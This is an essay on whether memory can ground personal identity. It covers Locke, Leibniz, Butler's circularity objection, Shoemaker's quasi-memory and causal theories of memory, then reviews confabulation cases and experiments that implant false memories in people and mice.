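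Leibniz adds that other people can supply what memory has lost. If an illness left a gap in his memory, witnesses could fill it, and a court could punish him on their testimony for a deliberate wrong he did during that period. If he forgot everything, including his name and how to read, he could still learn about his earlier life from others. He would keep his rights without having to be divided into two persons and inherit from himself.

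Locke gave outside evidence a smaller role than Leibniz did. In §22 he lets human courts punish a drunkard for what he cannot remember doing, but only because they cannot tell real from pretended ignorance. On the Day of Judgement the man's own conscience will accuse or excuse him. Leibniz thought witnesses could be right about a person's past when the person was wrong. Suppose a man confesses to a killing he sincerely seems to remember. If a self is whatever it takes as its own, he is the killer and there is nothing to investigate. Leibniz would first want to know whether anything else supported the confession.

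This is a large concession, because it limits the subject's special authority to the last few moments and makes his memory of anything earlier one piece of evidence among others. But Leibniz did not think the other evidence always outweighs memory. Witnesses might conspire to deceive, and he admitted that when a clear memory contradicts what everyone else can see, we would sometimes be unable to decide which was mistaken. Testimony can help people discover that a memory is false, but a memory might also be false when nobody could check it.

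### Whether Leibniz has a condition for genuine memory

Leibniz's trust in immediate memory suggests one possible condition, that the chain of memories connecting a person over time contain only immediate ones. This would exclude the neighbour, because the memory that made Wiggins his neighbour reached back some time. Weinberg reports that Mackie considered something similar on Locke's behalf. He suggested that each moment of awareness lasts a little while and overlaps with the next, and that these overlaps make someone the same person throughout a waking day.

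The difficulty arises with periods of unconsciousness, such as sleep. Mackie needed "memory bridges" to cross them, but a memory across an interval, such as this morning's memory of yesterday evening, is the sort that can deceive. Leibniz also allowed for gaps, but he did not think they interrupted the soul, because he believed it keeps impressions of everything that has ever happened to it, mostly too faint to notice. He held that the connection between these impressions makes it really the same individual. If Nestor's soul were now in a modern man, a sufficiently acute mind could read the record of Nestor's deeds there, even if the man himself could not.

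That condition would separate true memories from false ones. The king's soul would contain traces of a Sunday in England and perhaps of many evenings telling stories about Waterloo, but no trace of giving orders on the field. Leibniz came close to stating such a condition when he wrote that the appearance of self, if accompanied by truth, adds personal identity to real identity.

Leibniz does not seem to have kept to this view consistently. He wrote that if God changed a man's real identity in some extraordinary way, his personal identity would remain, provided that all the inner and outer appearances of identity stayed the same. Margaret Wilson accused him of inconsistency for holding both that we are immaterial substances and that personal identity could exist without sameness of substance. *Personal Identity in the Nouveaux Essais* answers that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of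 his sources. Leibniz thought that such a change of real identity would disrupt the order of things for no reason, so he too relied on God not to make it.

Even without that exception, the condition is of little use to the memory criterion. The king's memory is false because the soul that now has it never did the deed, and on this view souls stay the same whether or not anyone remembers anything. Locke could not adopt the condition, because he held that a person can survive a change of soul.

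## Requiring true memory without assuming identity

A memory theorist has to explain George IV's mistake about Waterloo without appealing to Leibniz's enduring soul, or to anything else that determines identity independently of memory. Noonan lists the conditions for a genuine memory and adds another whenever a false memory meets all those already listed.

He starts with two conditions: (1) the person must seem to remember the event, and (2) the apparent memory must match something that happened. Condition 1 excludes a king who says he was at Waterloo only to annoy Wellington. Condition 2 excludes apparent memories of deeds that nobody did. For example, the woman on the train seems to remember locking a door that stood open all day.

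Noonan asks only for a match "in an appropriate way", since few memories are perfect. *Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman, 2024) describes remembering a friend's dinner party, and how much fun it was, while wrongly picturing a guest who never came or a rickety table that the friend had already replaced. Most people would still call that remembering the party. Shoemaker adds that a memory must correspond to someone's awareness of the event at the time. Remembering firing a gun requires a different past awareness from remembering hearing somebody else fire it, even if both memories are of the same shot.

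The apparent memories that most threaten the memory criterion meet both conditions. The king's apparent memory may match what a general did, and Wiggins's matches, more or less, what his neighbour did to the latch. Noonan adds a hypnotist who gives someone an apparent memory exactly like another person's true one. He considers a further condition to exclude all these cases, (3) that the deed or experience was the rememberer's own. Shoemaker calls this the previous awareness condition, which requires anyone who remembers an event to have experienced it.

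In Schechtman's example, someone sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. People would ordinarily say the claim is a delusion because the person is not William the Conqueror. But a memory theorist wants to say that this person is not William because they do not remember his deeds, so the theorist can hardly use the fact that they are not William to explain why they do not remember them.

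### Butler's sentence and Shoemaker's sharper version

Philosophers usually trace this circularity objection to one sentence of Bishop Butler's. Butler wrote that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowledge depends on truth and does not create it. Noonan doubts that Butler was thinking about how to separate true memories from false ones. He reads Butler as making the simpler point that knowing something cannot be what makes it so. Reid made the same point more bluntly, comparing the idea to the absurd claim that the world was created because he believed it was.

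The memory theorist can already answer the simpler point, since the criterion can mention remembering *locking the door* without mentioning consciousness of *being* the person who locked it. Several critics, including Flew, replied that "I remember locking it" is short for "I remember myself locking it", so the criterion still refers to identity implicitly. According to Shoemaker, these critics think the criterion is like a definition of "red" on which a thing is red if somebody knows that it is red.

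Wiggins denied that the two phrases mean the same thing. He imagined a very cool paratrooper who forgets that he is to jump first, pays no attention to being first when he jumps, and doesn't remember it afterwards. The man remembers jumping, but may well say no if asked whether he remembers the first parachutist's jumping. Earlier he watched somebody check the first parachutist's equipment, without realising that it was his own. So he remembers the first parachutist's having his equipment checked, but he doesn't remember having his equipment checked. Wiggins admitted that the argument needs better examples, because these rely on a description, "the first parachutist", that the man fails to apply to himself.

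Even if Wiggins is right about the wording, the paratrooper remembers jumping only if he jumped. Shoemaker's version of the objection starts from the same point, that someone who really remembers an event must have witnessed it. But to establish that he really remembers it, and does not just seem to, we first have to establish that he is the same person who witnessed it. We therefore have to settle who he is before we can use his memory to settle it.

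As Noonan sees it, the alleged fault in defining identity in terms of memory is that the concept of identity comes first in the order of knowledge, so that nobody can apply the concept of memory without already being able to tell whether the rememberer did the remembered deed. Noonan does not count it as a fault that remembering a deed implies having done it, since any definition of identity in terms of memory should have that result. Nor does a definition become circular just because somebody could go on to define one of its words badly. "A bachelor is an unmarried man" is a good definition, and it leads in a circle only for a speaker who then explains "unmarried" as "being a bachelor or a spinster".

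The objection has force because nobody has yet named any difference between genuine and apparent memory except that the rememberer was there. If it were only about the order in which people find things out, it would not be decisive, since identity might consist in something that people usually discover by asking who was in the room. Shoemaker had once tried to avoid the problem by arguing that memory claims must, by the nature of memory, be generally true, so that people may trust one without first checking who performed the remembered act. By 1970 he no longer found that satisfactory. The argument would not have helped with the king anyway, since a claim of a generally reliable kind can still be false.

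### Locke's own way out

Noonan thinks Locke could have escaped the circle, because Locke distinguished persons from the thinking substances that do their thinking. He compares Locke's theory with the way the logician Gottlob Frege explained what it is for two directions to be the same:

- the direction of line *a* = the direction of line *b* if and only if *a* is parallel to *b*.

This explains sameness of direction through a relation between lines, and a reader can understand "parallel" without having the idea of a direction. Locke's criterion, set out in the same way, would be:

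- the person in whom substance *a* thinks at time *t* = the person in whom substance *b* thinks at time *t′* if and only if *a* at *t* is conscious of the same actions and experiences as *b* at *t′*.

Here persons correspond to directions and thinking substances to lines. The right-hand side does not mention persons, so the definition is not circular. But few philosophers today could adopt it, because few believe that each person has a thinking substance distinct from him. Noonan finds it hard to see how even Locke could distinguish the two when both think.

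The word "conscious" in Locke's criterion has to mean truly conscious, or the criterion would imply that the king was at Waterloo because he falsely remembers being there. If Locke excluded false memories by requiring that the same *substance* did the deed, consciousness could never pass from one substance to another, a possibility he wanted to allow. If he required that the same *person* did it, his definition would again be circular. The Fregean form removes the word "person" from the definition but leaves open what makes consciousness of a past deed true.

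### Two springs in a clock

According to the lecture notes in *Circularity objection*, Locke's defenders can either deny that the circle is a fault or explain memory without mentioning persons. Wiggins denied that it was a fault, and compared it to a clock. The mainspring drives the hairspring as it unwinds, and the hairspring controls how fast the mainspring unwinds. The clock works even though each spring presupposes the other, and Wiggins suggested that memory and identity regulate each other in the same way.

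He also challenged the claim that identity always has to be settled first. Suppose a man says he remembers planting a fig tree. The objector wants to establish that he is the person who planted it before accepting that he remembers doing so. Wiggins asked why the order should not sometimes be reversed. If surgeons had moved the man's brain into a new body, people might have to decide whether his thoughts about the tree were memories before they could say who he was. The objector would also need a way to establish identity without memory, and Wiggins pointed out that bodily continuity alone would count Jeremy Bentham, whose skeleton survives, among the persons still "knocking about the place".

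The clock analogy is weaker than it looks. A clockmaker can describe each spring separately, as a coil of steel of a certain length and stiffness, and then explain how the two affect each other. The objector complains that nobody has described memory separately from identity. Suppose we know only that the king is the general if and only if he remembers giving the orders, and that he remembers giving them only if he is the general. Then he may be the general with a true memory, or someone else with a delusion. Both possibilities are consistent with these two rules, so we can never show from the rules alone that his memory is false.

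Whether this circularity matters depends on what the criterion is for. *Circularity objection* says that a circle would certainly be a problem for anyone trying to show how persons are composed of more basic things. Wiggins had a different aim. He thought of a person as a living creature with a set of faculties, including sensation, desire, belief and movement, and thought that memory was one of several that together determine how to trace a person's life. Someone with that aim can accept some interdependence between memory and identity. But Wiggins wrote that once the criterion says "remembers" instead of "really or apparently remembers", we must still say "what really remembering really is", and he turned to the causes of memory to explain it.

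### Two hypnotists

Even if circularity is not a problem, there is a reason to look at causes, because Noonan's three conditions are not sufficient for true memory. He shows this with another case of hypnosis, in which a hypnotist gives Peter an apparent memory exactly like his wife's true memory of her first toothache. (Noonan tells the story about himself and the reader, not Peter and his wife.) Peter has completely forgotten his own first toothache, which was exactly like hers. He therefore meets all three conditions after the hypnosis: he seems to remember a toothache, his apparent memory matches a toothache that occurred, and that toothache was his.

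Still, Peter does not remember the toothache. The hypnotist created the apparent memory himself, using Peter's wife as his model, rather than recovering a buried one. He would have created exactly the same one if Peter had never had a toothache, so it is true by luck. Noonan concludes that a genuine memory must depend on the past experience, so that if the experience had been different, the memory would have been different too.

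In another version of the story, the hypnotist met Peter many years earlier and drew out very detailed accounts of his early life, in sessions that Peter has long since forgotten. The hypnotist now uses these accounts, which we can suppose he wrote down, to produce the apparent memory. Its accuracy is no longer a matter of luck, because if the pain had been on the left side, the hypnotist would have written that down, and Peter would now seem to remember a pain on the left. Noonan denies that this is memory either, because the causal connection is "of the wrong sort".

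He doesn't argue for that verdict, and some readers will feel less sure of it than of the verdict on the lucky hypnotist, because everything in Peter's new memory originally came from Peter. The best comparison may be with a man who reads in an old diary about a quarrel he has forgotten. The diary also gets its content from his experience, but nobody would say that reading about the quarrel makes him remember it. The hypnotist's notes work in the same way, except that they leave Peter with a vivid picture.

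What we say about Peter's case matters, even though he *is* the person who had the toothache, because the hypnotist could use the same notes on somebody else. A stranger would then have an apparent memory that matched Peter's toothache and depended on it in every detail. The previous awareness condition would exclude the stranger, because the toothache was not his, but a memory theorist wants to do without that condition. Without it, if any dependence on the past is enough, the stranger remembers Peter's toothache and the criterion implies that he is Peter. So the memory theorist needs (4), a causal condition strict enough to exclude the notes.

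### The painter, the fig tree and the trace

The usual source for such a condition is *Remembering*, a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Michaelian and Robins report in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* that Martin and Deutscher's theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory over the following decades. In *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, Sutton and Windhorst (2009) praise the paper for bringing together two usually separate ways of talking about memory, one about what remembering is like and the other about what causes it.

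Its best-known example, which *Remembering events* (2014) quotes, is about a painter. Someone asks him to paint an imaginary scene, and he paints a detailed farmyard, with a house of a certain shape and colour and various people in particular clothes. He believes he is making it all up, but his parents recognise it as a very accurate picture of a place he saw as a child. It is hard to believe he hit on all those details by chance, and the obvious explanation is that he is remembering the farm without knowing it.

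Unlike the king, the painter had a past experience that produced his present picture, but he lacks the king's sense of remembering. If Martin and Deutscher are right about him, remembering does not require seeming to remember, and Noonan's first condition is too strong as an account of memory in general. It may still be right for the memory criterion, because Locke rested identity on consciousness of past actions, and the painter is not conscious of having seen the farm. Either way, the example shows how much people rely on causes when they decide who is remembering, since the painter's own state of mind gave his parents no reason to think that he was.

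A causal condition also has to exclude what philosophers call relearning. In Wiggins's account of their paper, a man plants a fig tree and later completely forgets planting it. A friend tells him about it. Without noticing, he begins to imagine the scene, and then he forgets that anybody told him. He now seems to remember planting a fig tree, and he did plant one. Shoemaker adds that the friend may have heard the story from the man himself, before the man forgot it. His apparent memory then originates in his own experience of planting the tree but reaches him through another person, as Peter's reached him through the hypnotist's notes.

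Requiring that nobody else play any part in the chain would exclude these cases, but it would also exclude many genuine memories. People often recall something only after a hint. If a friend says "it was the day the dog ran off", the whole afternoon may come back to the man, including the heat and the broken spade, which his friend never knew about. He is remembering, even though he needed prompting. An account of memory therefore has to distinguish prompting from relearning, even though in both cases a man planted a tree, could no longer recall it, heard something from a friend and now has a picture of the planting.

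Wiggins reports that Martin and Deutscher tried many ways of stating the causal condition in "if … then" terms and found that none could both allow for prompting and pick out the right sort of connection. One test of this kind is whether the man would now seem to remember planting the tree if he had never planted it but had heard exactly the same words from his friend. He might after a full account of the planting, so that case counts as relearning, but he would not after the hint about the dog, so that case counts as memory.

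Two invented cases show the difficulty. Suppose the man has a strong imagination. The hint revives his memory of the old afternoon, but he would have imagined the same scene on hearing it even if that afternoon had never happened. He fails the test, although he is remembering. Now suppose instead that he got sunstroke while planting the tree, and it left him so suggestible that he pictures himself doing whatever people tell him he did. He has forgotten the planting, and a friend describes it to him. If he had never planted the tree, he would never have had the sunstroke, and his friend's description would not have made him picture the scene. He therefore passes the test, although he is only picturing what he hears.

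Martin and Deutscher concluded that no account of the connection would work unless it mentioned a memory trace, something the original experience leaves in the person that lasts until recall and helps to produce the memory. In prompting, the hint activates the trace, whereas in relearning the trace is gone or plays no part, and the content comes from the friend.

The trace must also have the right content. The sunstroke left the man with a lasting suggestibility that helps to produce his picture, so by a loose definition this suggestibility would be a trace of the planting. Deutscher's later formula, that we remember only to the extent that we retain something with the structure of what we recall, rules this out, because the man's suggestibility has no structure that corresponds to a spade or a tree and would have helped him just as readily to picture himself robbing a bank.

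Wiggins concluded from this that a trace needs some matter to carry it, since he could not conceive of memory linking an event to a later mind with nothing in between. Leibniz had also believed in traces, but as faint impressions in an immaterial soul. Wiggins objected that we understand such an impression only by modelling it on a material one and then adding that it is immaterial, which tells us nothing more. His argument gives a good reason to require something that lasts from the event to the recall. It is less clearly a reason to require that this thing be material, though it would be hard to name another candidate that anyone could investigate.

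### Perry's reply and the definition of quasi-memory

Perry (1975), in *Personal identity, memory and the problem of circularity*, opens by suggesting that Butler would probably think the same of recent memory theorists as he did of Locke. Ehring (1985), in *Personal identity and the causal theory of memory*, summarises Perry's answer to Butler as the claim that a causal model accounts better for genuine memory and does not use the concept of personal identity.

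The argument is easiest to follow in Perry's *A Dialogue on Personal Identity and Immortality* (1978), where a dying philosophy teacher discusses survival with a chaplain and a former student. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame notes, one speaker compares a person who really remembers some experiences with a hypnotic subject who only seems to remember them. The experiences themselves caused the rememberer's apparent memories, whereas the hypnotist caused the subject's. The speaker concludes, "We thus distinguish between the rememberer and the hypnotic subject, without appeal to identity."

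Unlike the clock analogy, this gives a reason why the king was not at Waterloo. Some general was aware of giving certain orders, and that awareness left a trace, but nothing in the king came from that trace in the way memories do. We can say this without knowing who the king is.

With the causal condition added, the full list for genuinely remembering a deed or experience is:

- (1) the person seems to remember it;
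- (2) the apparent memory matches it in an appropriate way;
- (3) the deed or experience was the person's own (the previous awareness condition);
- (4) a suitable chain of causes links the awareness someone had of it at the time to the present apparent memory (the causal condition).

Shoemaker calls the suitable kind of chain an "M-type" chain. He also noticed that condition 4 lets a memory theorist drop condition 3. On his resulting definition, a person quasi-remembers a past deed or experience if conditions 1, 2 and 4 hold, whether or not it was their own. Every genuine memory is therefore a quasi-memory, and the definition does not mention who did the deed.

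Condition 3 can't be dropped if that would readmit the earlier false memories. The table shows which conditions each of them meets, assuming that the king is sincere and that some general did what the king seems to remember.

| Case | (1) Seems to remember? | (2) Matches a past event? | (3) Own event? | (4) Suitable chain? | Genuine memory? | Quasi-memory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
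| George IV at Waterloo | Yes | Yes | No | No: at best, other men's stories | No | No |
| Wiggins's back door | Yes | Roughly | No | No: he would have had it anyway | No | No |
| The lucky hypnotist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: nothing came from the toothache | No | No |
| The hypnotist with the notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the content came through the notes | No | No |
| Recalling last night's dinner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

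The last two columns agree in every row. Like the previous awareness condition, the causal condition excludes the king and the neighbour. It also excludes the hypnotists, which the previous awareness condition could not. Noonan says that in the world as we know it, all quasi-memories are memories.

The retired clerk who seems to remember scoring the cup-winning goal was in the stand when another man scored it. Suppose that seeing the goal left a trace from which his present memory has grown. His memory then matches the scorer's awareness of taking the shot, but it comes from his own awareness of watching it. Shoemaker's definition excludes the clerk because it requires the chain to lead back to the *same* past awareness that the memory corresponds to. The memory criterion also needs the person to quasi-remember an action "from the inside", as the person who did it was aware of it, which Shoemaker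 distinguishes from quasi-remembering it "from the outside", as an onlooker was aware of it.

### Why the causal condition has to stay

If we dropped the causal condition along with the previous awareness condition, an apparent memory would only have to match somebody's past awareness. Shoemaker showed that we could then infer much less about the past from an accurate memory. Suppose someone seems to remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle and then from the middle to the bottom. If this is an accurate ordinary memory, one person watched one stone roll all the way down. If it only matches somebody's past awareness, there may have been no stone that rolled all the way down. One person may have watched a stone roll down the top half of a hill, while another, perhaps centuries later, watched a different stone roll down the lower half of a different hill.

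Place names would not help, because the quasi-rememberer could not rule out a city exactly like New York in some remote galaxy. Ordinary rememberers can ignore that city because they know they have never been there. Someone whose quasi-memories might come from anybody could not piece together even a small part of the world's history. A continuous causal chain through space and time solves most of this problem, because one could in principle trace it back to where and when the event occurred.

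Shoemaker uses quasi-memory to state a criterion of identity. He calls two total states of mind directly M-connected if the later one contains a quasi-memory that an M-type chain links to a corresponding awareness in the earlier one. Two states are M-connected if they are directly M-connected or if each is M-connected to some third state, so they can be connected even if the person has forgotten the earlier one. In a world where such chains never branch, M-connected states all belong to one person.

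The qualification about branching is needed because identity is one to one. If a person split like an amoeba, and both halves had quasi-memories of the original life, they could not both be the original person. Shoemaker uses this case to show that quasi-memory does not imply identity, and so cannot presuppose it. However, Noonan (1980), in *Memory and Quasi-Memory*, argues that quasi-memory fails as a defence against Butler if one thing really can become two.

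Shoemaker also answered his own point about checking. He imagined surgeons transplanting Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The resulting man, Brownson, wakes up with apparent memories that fit Brown's life. We can say that he has Brown's brain, that brains carry memories, and that his apparent memories would be different if Brown's life had been different. These facts show that the causal condition is satisfied. We don't have to say that Brownson has *retained* Brown's knowledge, which would beg the question because only someone who had the knowledge before can retain it. If there is also no sign that anyone else's memories connect with Brown's life in the same way, we can conclude that Brownson is Brown without first having to know who he was.

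This is a good answer to the charge that the checking must be circular, but it is weaker support for the memory criterion. The example works because Brownson has Brown's brain, and anyone who thought identity consisted in having the same brain would reach the same verdict without appealing to memory.

### What "suitable" leaves unexplained

The proposal now depends on which causal chains are suitable, which Shoemaker declined to specify. He thought this was easier to decide in particular cases than to explain in general. Perry's speaker says only that the earlier experiences must cause the memories "in the right way".

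Requiring a suitable chain to stay within one person would exclude the notes and the friend who retells the story of the fig tree, but it would also bring back the assumption that the causal condition was meant to replace. Much of the condition's appeal may come from examples in which the trace obviously stays where it was. Requiring the trace to stay in the same *brain* avoids the word "person", but the account then relies mostly on the brain, and Williams's view that memory theories need the body looks much more plausible.

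Wiggins suggests identifying the trace through whatever connection normally holds in the nervous system between rememberings and the incidents remembered. This is not circular, because we can point to ordinary cases of remembering and mean whatever process is at work in them, just as people could mean a particular metal by "gold" before anyone knew its chemistry. But the proposal ties memory to the way human beings happen to be built. Ehring objected that Perry's account covered only some persons, and the same objection would apply to Wiggins's if there could be persons who stored their pasts in some other way. The proposal also assumes that scientists will find one normal process, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that research on how people construct memories has intensified the debate over whether the causal theory can survive. Some philosophers have since given up the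 causal condition.

At the other extreme, one might accept any chain that gives people knowledge of the past without evidence or testimony. Noonan considers this and finds it too broad for a criterion of identity. Suppose children were born knowing, from the inside, what their parents had lived through. An only daughter might know what her father felt on the morning he left home. The chain between them would involve no hypnotist, notes or storyteller, and it need not branch. But she would not be her father, so an M-type chain has to do more than exclude evidence and testimony. Derek Parfit later distinguished several kinds of cause that a memory theorist might accept, some much wider than others.

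The account also leaves open how much of a memory has to come from the trace. Suppose the man who seems to remember falling into a pond when he was four really did fall in, and kept a trace of the cold and of somebody shouting. His sister's Christmas story supplied the weeds, the picnic and his age. Only the cold and the shouting reached him through a suitable causal chain, and he cannot tell which details came from the trace.

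## How false memories arise in people and animals

Doctors and psychologists meet people whose memories mix true and invented details. In *Awareness and confabulation*, Shanks, McGeown and colleagues describe HF, a retired businessman who had flown home with his wife from a holiday on another continent. He falsely recalled that hijackers had forced the plane to land in Moscow, where soldiers with automatic weapons came aboard and took him to the Kremlin to see President Putin.

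### Confabulation and delusional memory

HF was 74 when his doctors referred him, and he had been forgetful and telling strange stories for eighteen months. Scans showed mild brain shrinkage and a heavier loss of cells in the right hippocampus, which is important for memory. Over the next five years he declined in a way that suggested Alzheimer's disease.

Clinicians call fabricated memories like HF's confabulations. Some are "provoked", as when someone asks a patient what he had for lunch and he gives a plausible but false answer. HF's were "spontaneous", meaning that he volunteered them, and he believed them. He said that his daughter had married a rich Indian businessman with a tea plantation and a vineyard in the south of France, but his son-in-law was a painter and decorator who lived nearby.

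HF's hijack story started from a real flight. The rest may owe something to the fantasy and science fiction he enjoyed reading, and his wife said he had always exaggerated his achievements. The story is not a genuine memory because it matches no past event. The parts about the soldiers and the Kremlin also fail the causal condition, since HF never had an experience of them that could have left a trace. His memory of being on the plane may still have come from the real flight.

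The researchers tested how well HF could tell where his information came from. They showed him 80 short sentences describing events: 20 from his own life, 20 from public life, 10 from science fiction books he had read, and 30 that the researchers had made up. He had to say whether each event was real and, if so, whom it had happened to. He performed normally on events from his own life, but he treated about a fifth of the invented events and book plots as real, and credited them to himself, to someone he knew or to somebody else. Because that figure includes events he credited to other people, it overstates how often he mistook fiction for his own experience. There is also no comparison figure for healthy people, because the test was built around HF's life and nobody else could take it.

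HF had another, philosophically stranger symptom. On his first visit to Mauritius, he insisted that he had been there before. When he met two of the researchers for the first time, he told them he was certain he had seen them four or five weeks earlier. Neurologists call this *déjà vécu*, the feeling of having already lived through what is happening now. HF was right about what the researchers looked like, but there was no earlier meeting for his apparent memory to match or come from.

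When HF saw things for the first time, he had what Locke called the "additional Perception" of having perceived them before. (A patient known as R.B. had roughly the opposite problem, since he recalled his own past accurately without feeling that it was his.) *Memory disorders in psychiatric practice* (Berrios and Hodges, 2000) reports that many nineteenth-century writers explained both *déjà vu* and confabulation as new experiences that some abnormal factor makes people mistake for memories.

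Other patients recall something real but put it at the wrong time. A man in hospital might say he spent this morning at the office, and accurately describe a morning he spent there twenty years ago. One theory is that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, normally suppresses memories that do not fit the present, and that damage to it lets them through. Shanks and colleagues gave HF a test based on this theory, and he did about as well as five healthy men on most of it, so the theory probably does not explain his case.

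A misdated memory does little harm to the memory criterion. The man in the hospital bed did spend the morning he remembers at the office, and his memory may well come from it through a good trace, so he is wrong only about the date. This is a problem only for a version of the criterion that accepts apparent memories. On that version, if a temporary clerk spent this morning at his old desk, the patient might have to be the clerk, because he seems to remember being there this morning.

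People with psychosis can become convinced that they remember events that never happened. A woman with schizophrenia might become certain at thirty that she remembers a surgeon fitting a transmitter in her throat when she was six. If she had her tonsils out at that age, her memory of the ward would be genuine, but the transmitter matches no past event and comes from her illness. Aristotle described such people in a passage that Berrios and Hodges reproduce. He wrote that Antiphenon of Oreus and other deranged people spoke of their mental pictures as if the events had happened and they remembered them. Clinicians still disagree about whether confabulations like HF's, which were both fabricated and delusive, are continuous with delusions or separate from them.

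### Lost in the mall

HF needed no persuasion, but Loftus and Pickrell wanted to know whether one person could give another a false memory by suggestion. At the time, some psychologists feared that therapists were unwittingly planting memories of abuse in their clients. For *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell collected true stories about the childhoods of 24 adults from older relatives. They gave each adult three true stories and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall, and pretended that the relative had supplied all four. The participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed it in two interviews. Six of the 24 reported a full or partial memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that such memories can exist, but did not claim to know how common they are.

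Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. They turned away another 63 whose relatives thought they might really have got lost as children. In one of the invented stories, a five-year-old runs ahead into Dunnes Stores to choose some sweets, can't find her mother, and cries until an elderly lady helps her. If people remembered nothing, the interviewers encouraged them to imagine the scene. One participant said in her second interview that she had remembered none of it the week before but now had "snapshots" in her head, including an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

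Pairs of researchers then read the transcripts and sorted them by these rules:

- A full memory meant that the person substantially remembered the event, even if they guessed at minor details.
- A partial memory meant that the person remembered some element of it, however small. Speculation alone did not count.
- Everything else counted as no memory, including remarks such as "I suppose my mam would have been upset".

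By these rules, 15% of participants had a false memory when they first wrote about the story, 19% had one at the first interview and 35% at the second. Most of these memories were partial, and only 8% of participants had a full one by the end.

The researchers also asked the participants themselves what they remembered. Just before learning the truth, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. The second group had only a false belief about their past, which doesn't threaten the memory criterion. The 14% figure is probably the best estimate of how many people had the kind of memory Locke meant, because he based identity on how the past appears to the person. Even that figure comes from a yes-or-no question, asked after friendly interviewers had spent weeks encouraging people to try harder to remember.

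The usual estimate for experiments of this kind comes from Scoboria and colleagues, who in 2017 pooled 423 memory reports from eight studies and scored them all by the same scheme. According to a summary by Murphy and colleagues, about 30% of participants had a full or partial false memory, and a further 23% accepted the suggestion to some degree without remembering the event.

Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, thought that even these rates were much too high. They checked the Irish transcripts that Murphy's team had counted as false memories to see how many of six core details of the invented story each person recalled. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Being lost was missing from 20% of the supposedly full memories and 58% of the partial ones. About half of the people with false memories also described something that might really have happened to them, such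 as getting lost in a different shop. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, explain that Andrews and Brewin then excluded these people, required a minimum number of core details, and took account of what participants said about their own memories. This lowered the rate from 35% to 4%.

Wade, a psychologist who has run many such experiments, was among those who replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), which rejects the 4% figure and adds that even a low rate can matter in practice. This seems right for the courts, and even more so for the philosophy, where a single sincere false memory is enough to show that people can seem to remember something without remembering it. Both sides' exact rates are also hard to defend, because coders' agreement fell as low as 0.60 in the Irish study and 0.49 in the reanalysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect and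 0 is no better than chance. Szojka and colleagues point out that the usual standard is 0.8, or sometimes 0.7, and doubt that scoring the data again with the same rules would reproduce either team's results.

### Remembering a crime that never happened

Unlike getting lost as a child, committing a crime can deserve punishment, and Locke cared most about deeds that do. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to implant memories of crimes. They told young adults that as teenagers they had committed a crime, such as theft or assault, that had brought them into contact with the police. Over three interviews, they asked people to picture the scene and supplied a few false details, including where it happened and which friend was there. They reported that 21 of 30 people (70%) developed rich false memories. Shaw said in the Association for Psychological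 Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened* that this took only three hours of friendly interviewing.

That is more than twice the usual rate. In *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017) suspected that the scoring was responsible. They had two trained judges rescore the same reports, first by Shaw and Porter's rules and then by two other schemes, one from Lindsay and colleagues (2004) and one from Scoboria's pooled analysis.

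| Scoring scheme | What counts as a false memory | False memory | Belief or images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw and Porter | Six criteria, including at least ten details, the place, the friend's name, and having believed that the event happened | 70% | 10% |
| Lindsay and colleagues | The person appears to believe that he is remembering the event | 30% | 43% |
| Scoboria and colleagues | The person accepts the event at least moderately, with some imagery and elaboration | 26% | 43% |

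Shaw and Porter chose not to separate remembering from believing, because they doubted that the existing schemes could do so meaningfully. They considered their six criteria very conservative, but the one about the person's own state of mind is that he *believed* he had forgotten the event and that it had really happened. Someone who trusted the interviewer and guessed at ten details could honestly report this belief without seeming to remember anything.

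Wade and colleagues also asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the reports that Shaw and Porter had counted as false memories. The readers rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the person had an experience of remembering. In two experiments they gave average ratings of 66 and 52 to the reports that the judges had rescored as memories under Lindsay's scheme, and only 17 and 22 to those the judges had rescored as beliefs. Shaw has since argued, as Murphy and colleagues note, that participants are best placed to say what their own memories are. That is a reasonable objection to all scoring by outsiders, but it does not support the 70%, because believing in a crime is not the same as reporting a memory of it. (Other researchers found numerical errors in the 2015 paper as well, although The Psychologist reported that they did not alter the headline findings.)

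About eight of the 30 people still seemed to remember committing a crime. Their apparent memories matched no event, and came from the interviewers' suggestions and the participants' own efforts to imagine the crime. Like the case of the woman on the train, these cases are not counterexamples to the memory criterion. But an interviewer who described a real unsolved theft could produce a counterexample, along with a false confession.

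### Stimulating the brains of mice

Experimenters can also create false memories by acting directly on the brain instead of using stories. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez and colleagues altered mice so that brain cells active during a chosen period would later respond to light.

1. A mouse explored a harmless chamber, A. The cells that were active in one part of its hippocampus became sensitive to light.
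2. The researchers moved it to a different chamber, B, and gave it shocks to the feet while a light reactivated the cells from chamber A.
3. They put it back in chamber A, where nothing bad had ever happened to it. It froze, as frightened mice do, more than control mice did. It did not show this extra fear in a third chamber, C.

If the mouse seemed to remember a shock in chamber A, its memory was false, because it had received the shock in chamber B. Each part of the memory still came from the effect of a real experience, since the mouse had explored A and had felt the shock, but the two had not happened together.

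It is doubtful whether the mouse seemed to remember anything. Its freezing shows that it had learned to fear the chamber, but it could fear the chamber without representing any earlier event there. Similarly, a person can feel sick at the smell of gin because of a night he has completely forgotten. He isn't conscious of having drunk the gin, and Locke required consciousness of past actions. A mouse cannot tell us whether its fear comes with a memory. Even if it does remember something, it remembers being shocked, which is not something it did.

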